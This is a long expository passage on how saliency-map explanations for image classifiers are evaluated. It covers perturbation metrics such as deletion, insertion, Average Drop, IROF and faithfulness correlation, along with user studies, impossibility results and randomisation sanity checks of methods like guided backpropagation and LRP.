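Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image and replace deleted pixels with a constant value in the deletion test. If insertion started from a plain grey canvas, the sharp edges of a restored oval patch could make it look like a balloon to the classifier. Blurring the canvas avoids these edges. The deletion test doesn't use blur because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which can fill in the details from the surroundings.

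On a large photo collection with the ResNet50 network, RISE had a deletion AUC of 0.108 and an insertion AUC of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE scored best on both tests, but it comes from the same paper as the tests and, like them, works by blacking out parts of the image and recording the probability. Petsiuk and colleagues list no score for a random map, so it's hard to judge how large these differences are.

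### Average Drop

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients position by position, also objected to scoring heatmaps against drawn boxes. A widely used alternative from that paper is Average Drop. It scales the heatmap to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that hot regions stay visible and cold ones go dark. If $p_i$ is the class probability for image $i$ and $o_i$ is the probability after masking, then over $N$ images

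$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;p_i-o_i)}{p_i}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%, a rise counts as zero, and lower scores are better. Like insertion, the test checks whether the highlighted pixels are enough for the classifier to reach its answer.

But Average Drop doesn't penalise a map for highlighting too much. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score of zero. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrated this with a nearly uniform map called Fake-CAM, which scored 0.15 on one network, against 66.42 for Grad-CAM and 26.13 for the best real method. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tried a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels. Its score was comparable to that of real methods, presumably because a photograph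 at half brightness is still easy to recognise.

A random map covers the image with dark speckles. In the three-pixel network, a map with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would lower the class score by about 50% on average. For a real classifier, the drop depends on how robust it is to speckles.

Published versions of the formula differ. Domeniconi and colleagues print the masked probability in the denominator, which would turn the 25% above into 33%. In *G-CAME* (2023), which explains object detectors, the formula replaces the hottest pixels and keeps the rest, so a large drop would be a good sign. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check which denominator each uses and which pixels each replaces.

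### Faithfulness correlation

The tests so far ignore much of the information in the map's values. Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, checks whether the values are in proportion to the changes in output. It draws many random sets $S$ of pixels, all of the same size, and replaces each set with a fill value. Then it computes the correlation between the total heat in the set and the fall in the output:

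$$\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{j\in S}R_j,\;\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to\text{fill}})\Big)$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores 0 on average. A uniform map has no score, because its total heat is the same for every set. An image has too many sets to test them all, so the score is an estimate, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate.

Shanklin and colleagues discuss a related measure called explanation infidelity, for which lower is better. It multiplies each pixel's value in the map by the change in that pixel, and takes the squared difference between this forecast and the actual change in the score. If we black out one pixel at a time in the three-pixel network, the score falls by 4, 1 and -1, and the tests give:

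| Map | Deletion AUC | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient $(2,1,-1)$ | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Gradient times input $(4,1,-1)$ | 1/3 | 1.00 | 5.33 |
| Guided backpropagation $(2,2,0)$ | 1/3 or 4/3 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Deletion doesn't distinguish between the first two maps, faithfulness correlation ranks gradient times input higher, and infidelity ranks the plain gradient higher. Infidelity penalizes gradient times input because it multiplies the map by the pixel's value, which that map already includes. For pixel 1, this gives a predicted fall of 8 when the real fall is 4. Both maps are correct, but the gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contributions.

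Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements do not mean one test measures faithfulness badly. The choice between tests should depend on what the map is for. If an engineer wants to send an inspector only the bright region of each image, insertion fits better, because that region has to contain enough evidence. Deletion fits better if the engineer wants to know whether the classifier still rejects a part once a dark band at the edge is covered.

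### Removing whole segments

Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so removing one of them may change nothing even if the patch around it is essential. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF* (iterative removal of features), therefore remove superpixels. They cut the image into segments, rank the segments by mean heat and replace them one by one with the mean colour of the dataset. They divide each output by the output for the intact image, which lets them compare curves from different images, and measure the area over the curve (AOC). For $N$ images with $L$ segments each,

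$$\mathrm{IROF}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{AOC}\left(\frac{f(x_i^{(l)})}{f(x_i^{(0)})}\right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

A higher IROF score is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains how removing segments instead of pixels can change a ranking of methods. A method that finds the few pixels whose removal most disturbs the network may score higher on deletion than a method that finds the right regions, but lower on IROF. IROF also takes less computation. With 100 segments it needs about 100 runs of the classifier, whereas removing the pixels of a 224-by-224 image one at a time would need 50,176.

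Rieger and Hansen also used forty images to check how well several tests could distinguish the plain gradient from random removal. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the gradient were no better than chance. It was 0.000004 for IROF, 0.009 for Samek and colleagues' test and 0.04 for removing single pixels. These figures depend heavily on the fill value. When the fill was black instead of the mean colour, the p-value for IROF rose to 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.05, although Rieger and Hansen write that all the p-values are below that limit.

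They also scored two maps that don't depend on the classifier, a random one and the output of an edge detector. On everyday photographs, every saliency method beat the random map, and all but LIME beat the edge detector. The results for a classifier of skin diseases were less reassuring:

| Map | IROF |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 35.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 33.0 |
| Edge detector | 30.3 |
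| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 |
| Plain gradient | 25.7 |
| LIME | 23.2 |
| Random | 19.2 |

The edge detector did better than three real saliency methods. Its ranking may be right for this classifier, since the border of a skin lesion could well be important evidence. But a good score doesn't show that a method's heatmaps depend on the classifier. Randomisation tests check that directly. An edge detector is also a harder baseline to beat than a random map, and it takes almost no effort to include.

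### Stability and sparseness

Researchers often report two other properties beside faithfulness. A method is stable if similar images with similar outputs get similar maps. Bhatt and colleagues measure the opposite, which they call sensitivity. Maximum sensitivity is the largest distance $D$ between the map for an image $x$ and the map for any nearby image $z$ with the same output:

$$\max_{z\ \text{near}\ x,\; f(z)=f(x)} D\big(R(x),R(z)\big)$$

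A map is sparse if its heat is concentrated on a few pixels. Bhatt and colleagues measure this by entropy, where $q_j$ is pixel $j$'s share of the total heat, ignoring signs:

$$-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j, \qquad q_j=\frac{|R_j|}{\sum_i|R_i|}$$

The entropy is zero if all the heat is on one pixel and highest if every pixel has an equal share.

Stability and sparsity make maps easier to use, but a map can have both and still be wrong about the classifier. If two photographs of the same part get the same answer but very different maps, an inspector won't know how to interpret them, and a few bright spots are easier to take in than thousands of faint ones. However, a method that always highlights only the centre pixel is perfectly stable and sparse, whatever the classifier does. In the three-pixel network, the map $(0,0,1)$ is sparser than gradient times input, with an entropy of 0 compared with 0.87.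 But it ranks pixel 3 first, so its deletion AUC is at least 8/3, worse than the random average of 2.

A faithful map can also lack both properties. If the classifier adds up the brightness of every pixel in an evenly lit image, the correct map is uniform and has the highest possible entropy. The gradient of the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is unstable near $x=1$. It falls from 1 at $x=0.99$ to 0 at $x=1.01$, while the output rises only from 0.99 to 1, and it is correct at both points.

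Stability is also easy to improve artificially. Bhatt and colleagues proved that if two methods' maps are combined in a weighted average, the combined map's average sensitivity over nearby images is at most the same weighted average of the two methods' sensitivities. Averaging any map with a fixed picture therefore halves its sensitivity without adding information about the classifier.

Samek and colleagues treated sparseness as a secondary criterion and estimated it from file size, since tidier images compress better. On one collection, LRP maps averaged 154 kB and gradient maps 177 kB. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared methods on measures including insertion, localisation and stability. No method came first on every measure, although Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most.

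Combining several measures into one score doesn't necessarily help. Domeniconi and colleagues examined ADCC, which combines Average Drop with a measure of how much of the map is active and a check that the map stays similar when the method explains the masked image. They found that a map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere scored comparably to real methods.

### Toolkits and learned rankings

Researchers no longer have to program each test themselves. Quantus, a widely used software toolkit, implements many of them in categories such as faithfulness, robustness (stability) and complexity (the opposite of sparseness). Users supply the classifier, images and heatmaps, and can easily run several tests on the same maps. They still have to decide which tests fit their purpose and choose settings such as the fill value.

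Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) give an example of choosing by faithfulness tests in *NObSP*, their paper on a method that splits a network's prediction into contributions from its inputs. They use faithfulness correlation for tabular data. For heatmaps like those of CAM, they delete whole regions, because removing single pixels doesn't suit such coarse maps. They report sparseness for both. In their view, no single measure is neutral between families of methods, so they report several and point out the bias of each.

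Some researchers now use the tests to train saliency methods. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains a network to produce a map in one pass, using an objective that combines ten faithfulness measures. Part of the training relies on maps from existing methods. When trained only on those maps, the network was limited by the methods that produced them, but training failed to converge without them.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer directly on deletion and insertion. The difficulty is that both tests depend on sorting the pixels. A tiny change to the map usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is zero and the explainer can't learn from it. Their method, AHA, replaces the sort with a soft version:

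1. Divide the map into a grid and take the mean heat of each cell.
2. Compare every cell's heat with evenly spaced target values, one for each rank. The closer the match, the larger the cell's share of that rank.
3. Adjust the shares until every cell's shares add up to one and every rank's shares do too.
4. Add up each cell's shares of the first $k$ ranks to get a soft mask of the top $k$ cells, with values between 0 and 1.
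5. Use these masks to delete and insert parts of the image, and adjust the explainer to lower the deletion AUC and raise the insertion AUC.

The grid has between 7 and 28 cells per side and changes at random during training. Schinagl and colleagues avoid ranking single pixels because an explainer that ranked them could learn patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They also penalise isolated bright pixels.

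They tested AHA on a vision transformer with 50,000 photographs and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred fills. TIS, which removes image patches and measures the effect, was the best of the earlier methods on both tests:

| Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Average Drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
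| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 0.547 |

AHA is about seventy times faster than TIS and slightly better on deletion. But it was trained to do well on deletion and insertion, so good results there are expected. TIS does better than both versions of AHA on Average Drop, which wasn't part of the training. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation, and that the results depend on the fill value. Other researchers object that the altered images are unlike anything the classifier was trained on, and have proposed retraining the classifier (ROAR) or using less conspicuous fills (ROAD).

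The speed also has a drawback. Without refinement, AHA computes the map from the image and the class alone, without running the classifier. The map is a prediction of which regions would matter, learned from the classifier's behaviour on the training images. If the classifier rejects a part for an unusual reason, the explainer may not have been trained on anything like it. The refinement steps do run the classifier on the image in question and use the results to adjust the explainer, so they are worth the extra half second for a single puzzling part.

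## The case for choosing by what people can do with the map

Faithfulness tests don't involve people, so a saliency method can pass them all and still produce heatmaps that nobody can use. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue for judging a method by whether it helps people understand their classifier. On this view, a heatmap is good if people do their task better with it than without it. For example, an inspector might need to decide whether the classifier was right to reject a part, or an engineer might want to predict how the classifier will treat the next batch.

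Testing a heatmap this way requires a specific task, a measure of how well people do it, and a comparison group that works without heatmaps. Several of the studies below have no comparison group, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### Liking a map and working better with it

People's opinions of a heatmap can differ from what they can do with it. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who knew machine learning but had never worked with explanations. In one survey, participants saw an animal photograph with four heatmaps, one for each of the classifier's top four classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. They were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best of the nine methods, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With FullGrad, a gradient method that also takes the network's bias terms into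 account, they were right 23.7% of the time.

In another survey, participants rated how consistently the maps for several birds of one species highlighted the same parts. FullGrad came first with 4.51 out of 5 and Grad-CAM came last with 3.22. Each survey had only 20 to 25 responses, and the two used different photographs and classifiers, so the exact order means little. Still, a team that chose by the ratings would have picked FullGrad, whose maps did not help people recognise the right class.

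### Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared participants' opinions of saliency maps, their performance with them and mathematical metrics in one experiment, reported in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. They recruited graduates in information or communication technology, kept 168 after exclusions and report analyses of 166. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods. The classifier was ResNet50, a standard network for classifying everyday photographs.

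For each of twelve classes, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class the classifier gets right. They also predicted which of six more photographs of the class the classifier would label correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
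| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of heat inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, but the difference between them and guided backpropagation users could be chance. Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire would not have revealed Grad-CAM's advantage. Kares and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that guided backpropagation would do best on both opinions and performance.

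Grad-CAM's advantage is small, and the way the maps were displayed may explain some of it. Grad-CAM's heat lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it. All groups could see the original just above the map, but only Grad-CAM users didn't have to match the two. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it ranks the three methods without showing that any of them helps. Someone who ignored the maps and gave the same sensible percentage for every class might have done as well.

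A different method, guided backpropagation, did best on the metrics. It had the best value on four of the seven, while Grad-CAM had the best on two and LIME on one. Guided backpropagation's count could be five, because Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as better, but in Quantus, the toolkit they used, a high score normally means a more concentrated map.

They also checked whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. A lower deletion AUC went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, and more heat inside the object's box went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. In other cases, better scores went with worse estimates, as with a higher insertion AUC for LIME. These results rest on only twelve classes, which differ in many ways besides their heatmaps, so I would not use any of these scores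 as a proxy for human performance.

### Working with and without heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a group without heatmaps. They showed 320 lay users photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. One group saw only this. Each of the other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, a map from a masking method called Extremal Perturbation, a map that highlights conspicuous objects without using the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. The test mixed ordinary photographs with ones altered to fool the classifier.

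| Extra information | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday objects, the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly, and people did better with similar photographs than with either Grad-CAM or the map that ignores the classifier. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs than with no explanation.

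Heatmaps look more useful when the photographs are unaltered and the results are weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice. For everyday objects, accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown heatmaps beat the threshold by 6 to 8 points. But the map that doesn't use the classifier produced a similar gain, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

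Colin and colleagues chose a task where pointing at the object isn't enough. Their participants had to learn to predict the classifier, including its mistakes. They studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. Then they predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and repeated the cycle twice. The study had 1,150 participants, with about 30 per group in the analysis. The scores below divide each group's accuracy by that of a group that never saw heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped:

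| Training maps | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people with the huskies, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly helped with the leaves. One likely reason is that a coarse map is enough to show snow, but veins and leaf edges need a finer one. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients after a pilot because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. Doing the same for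 the leaves would have ruled out two of the three methods that significantly helped.

None of the heatmaps helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If two species differ in the shape of their ears, heat on the ears doesn't show which shape the classifier associates with which species. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but they tested only three pairs of classes, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. This limitation would matter in a factory, where a harmless mark and a scratch can appear in the same spot.

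The automatic tests predicted these outcomes poorly. In Colin and colleagues' study, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Nguyen and colleagues compared three localisation scores with people's accuracy and found correlations of at most 0.22.

### When the classifier is wrong

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its explanation, but no species name, and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones, so they caught only about a third of the errors.

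In another task, participants saw four possible bird species with their heatmaps and had to choose the correct one. Those using Grad-CAM chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, against 25% for guessing. The maps therefore helped mainly when the classifier was already right. The participants were not bird experts, and an inspector who knows the parts might notice more. But that inspector might also do well without a heatmap, and checking this would require a comparison group that works without one.

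### What an attribution cannot tell anyone

The user studies measure what particular people managed to infer, but *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that applies however skilled the user is. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the values add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear means that the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. For moderately rich families of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

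Three small networks illustrate the problem. Each has one input, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | If the input rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| $2x-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

With one input, completeness alone fixes the attribution at 1, so nobody could use it to tell which network they had. With many pixels, linearity causes the same problem. We can add to any network a term that depends only on pixel 1 and equals 0 near the image and -5 at the baseline. The network's behavior near the image doesn't change, but Integrated Gradients gives pixel 1 an extra 5.

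None of these attributions is wrong, but they don't predict what a small change would do. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and a trained network may not be one of the cases where it does. But in Bilodeau and colleagues' image experiments, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, also performed close to chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the end task concretely and then query the model directly. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier would still reject a part with a fainter scratch can lighten the scratch in the image and run the classifier again. A few such runs answer the question without any attribution, but the engineer has to know what to test. Nobody thought to test the source tag on the horse pictures until a heatmap highlighted it. This suggests using heatmaps to find features worth testing, then altering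 those features in the images to see whether the classifier's output changes.

### Why this class rather than that one

Defining the task also means choosing the question the map should answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies questions by whether they concern one class ("Why husky?") or contrast it with another ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a narrow class or a broad group ("Why dog?"). An inspector might ask why the classifier called a part defective, or why it reported a scratch and not a stain.

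The answers can differ in sign. In the three-pixel network, gradient times input for class A is $(4,1,-1)$, so pixel 3 counts against A. To ask why A rather than B, we can explain the difference between the scores:

$$S_A-S_B=(2h_1-h_2)-(h_1-2h_2)=h_1+h_2$$

Its gradient is $(1,2,1)$, and multiplying by the image $(2,1,1)$ gives $(2,2,1)$. Pixel 3 now counts in favour of A. Blacking it out confirms both maps. The score for A rises from 4 to 5, but the score for B rises from -1 to 1, so A's lead shrinks from 5 to 4. Someone who used the ordinary map to explain the choice between A and B would wrongly conclude that pixel 3 favours B.

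Ordinary deletion tests measure the effect on only one class, so Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for contrasts between classes and for groups of classes. One removes the pixels that a map marks as favouring one class over another, in steps from 10% to 90% of the image, and measures how far the other class then pulls ahead. On ResNet-50 and everyday photographs, Grad-CAM adapted to contrasts scored 22.64 and Integrated Gradients 13.48. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, scored highest at 25.07. All four metrics are perturbation tests, so they check whether a contrastive map is faithful, but only a user study could show whether it helps anyone.

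### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further in her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Where mistakes could do serious harm, she thinks people should instead use a model whose own reasoning they can follow. She also disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

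One reply is that a model can be interpretable by design and still be hard to understand. Kim and colleagues tested three such models on bird images. BagNet adds up evidence from small image regions, so its heatmap is part of the calculation. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, compares parts of the image with stored patches from training photographs. ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. When the classifier was right, participants picked the correct class from four explanations 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, compared with 54.5% for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree.

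BagNet always chooses the class with the most heat, so participants could have identified its answer just by finding the reddest map. They identified it about half the time, even when BagNet was right. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's own judgements of similarity (0.06), although most participants understood how a decision tree works. The full tree, with 511 decision points, overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the study showed participants the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two themselves.

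Rudin's argument is mainly about whether an explanation is true to the model, so these results don't refute it. A specialist with enough time could check BagNet's sum region by region, which is impossible with a Grad-CAM map of an ordinary network. Participants also accepted a smaller share of wrong predictions with BagNet (57.6%) and ProtoPNet (53.6%) than with Grad-CAM (67.2%), though still more than half. But the study does undermine the assumption that exposing a model's reasoning is enough for people to follow it.

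## Does a heatmap that looks right show what the classifier used?

A good-looking heatmap is evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful maps would usually look worse. Suppose an engineer gives a new saliency method a 50% chance of being faithful, and faithful maps look right 90% of the time. If unfaithful maps look right only 20% of the time, a map that looks right raises the engineer's confidence to 82%:

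$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{looks right})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.82$$

If unfaithful maps also look right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.5, and the engineer has learned nothing from the picture.

Shortcuts make a heatmap's appearance less informative, because a faithful map of a classifier that relies on a shortcut looks wrong. If a third of classifiers rely on one, faithful maps look right only about 60% of the time. If unfaithful maps still look right 90% of the time, the probability that a method is faithful, given a map that looks right, falls to 0.40, so looking right counts slightly against the method. Trying several methods and keeping the map that looks best also weakens the evidence. If five unfaithful methods each have an independent 20% chance of producing a map that looks right, there is a 67% chance that at least one will.

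Nobody knows these rates for a real factory, but a researcher can find out what a method's maps look like when the classifier has learned nothing by running the method on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison for interpretability research in general. The paper treats the randomised network as a null hypothesis, and describes it as a minimal requirement that a finding be distinguishable from what that network produces. Several popular saliency methods did poorly on this test.

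### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues devised two randomisation tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from last to first, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. They also randomised single layers on their own. A fully randomised network can't recognise anything, so a method that explains recognition should produce a different heatmap for it than for the trained network.

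In the label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained a network on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of the training images right. The network could do this only by memorising which image had which label, and on new images it was no better than guessing. The paper then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The weight test covered Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, whose weights were scrambled in 17 steps. It also covered small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test covered only the digits and clothing.

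They compared two maps using the rank correlation between their pixels, with and without the signs of the values. For photographs, they also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. A heatmap and an image of pure noise scored close to 0 on all four measures.

| Method | Weights scrambled | Labels scrambled |
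|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. They also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who found the first convincing would have had the same reason to trust the second.

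Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input seem to reflect what the network does depends on how you compare their maps. Both methods multiply by the image, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. Take three pixels with values $(10,5,1)$. A gradient of $(1,-1,1)$ gives the map $(10,-5,1)$, and a gradient of $(-1,1,1)$ gives $(-10,5,1)$. If the software displays absolute values, the two maps are identical, but with the signs kept, they rank the pixels in opposite order. Similarly, the shape of a bird in a photograph remained visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, although the signed rank correlation with the original map had dropped to zero almost at once.

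Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear-cut than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, and because SSIM compares local patterns, it may be high for two smooth blobs even when they are in different places.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared each method's maps with the output of an edge detector, and those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. When the team blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges, guided backpropagation produced much the same map as before.

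They traced this partly to convolution itself. Consider a row of pixels and one filter with arbitrary weights of 1 and -0.5, so that each hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-0.5x_{i+1})$, and let the score be the sum of all the units. For the image $(1,1,1,1,5,5,5,5)$, every unit is active except the one that straddles the edge. Leaving out the first and last pixels, the gradient is

$$(0.5,\;0.5,\;-0.5,\;1,\;0.5,\;0.5)$$

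Even the plain gradient can trace outlines in a very simple untrained network, because it is constant in the flat areas of the image and changes only at the edge.

### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation makes clear pictures. In a network with random weights, the method approximately reconstructs the input image.

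For example, suppose a patch has two pixels, $(3,1)$, and a network has the filters $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, along with their negatives. Only the four listed filters respond positively to the patch, and they add up to the patch itself. Suppose also that the network has two copies of every filter, which feed the class score with weights of 1 and -1. The copies cancel, so the class score is 0 for every possible image, and the gradient is correctly 0 too. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signals and lets the positive ones through, so its map is $(3,1)$. This is an exact copy of the input, even though the network can't distinguish any image from any other. A second class with the two weights swapped would get the same map.

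The copy is exact because of the choice of filters. Nie and colleagues prove that random filters give approximately the same result if there are enough of them. For 3 by 3 pixel filters on a colour image, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. The number needed grows with filter size, which is why the small filters of convolutional networks matter. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. A random network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, gave a worse picture than a random convolutional network with 64 filters. The plain gradient gave only noise in these networks, because the positive and negative signals largely cancelled.

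In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Trained filters respond to edges and other specific patterns, so smooth patches drop out and the background darkens. But this filtering is almost the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs, using VGG-16, an older photograph classifier. The plain gradient's maps differed far more between classes than guided backpropagation's did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

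In their other experiments, a network with trained convolutional layers and random weights in the final layers produced almost the same guided map as the fully trained network. Scrambling an early convolutional layer changed the map more than scrambling a late one. The map therefore contains some information about what the convolutional layers pass on, but very little about how the final layers turn that into an answer.

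The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both looked right in the pictures from Bosch. But guided backpropagation would probably highlight any high-contrast flaw even if the network were untrained, so its map is weak evidence of what the classifier used. The plain gradient tends to give noise when a network has learned nothing. If its map picks out the flaws, that is better evidence that the classifier responds to them, even though the picture is less attractive.

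### Why some LRP maps ignore the last layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a related problem in many methods that modify backpropagation, including common LRP rules. As the signal moves back through the layers, it gradually loses information about where it started, a problem they call convergence.

It happens when a rule lets only positive contributions through, as the alpha-beta rule does with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. Relevance for class A starts at the first unit and relevance for class B at the second:

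| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 4 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) |

After four layers, the two maps are practically the same. Negative weights can keep them different. If each unit passes twice its signal to the unit below it and subtracts its signal from the other, class A arrives as $(41,-40)$ and class B as $(-40,41)$. Sixt and colleagues therefore exempt methods that use the true gradient or treat the network as a black box, though they warn that those methods may have other faults. They also propose measuring how similar two different signals become as they pass down the layers, so that developers can check a new rule.

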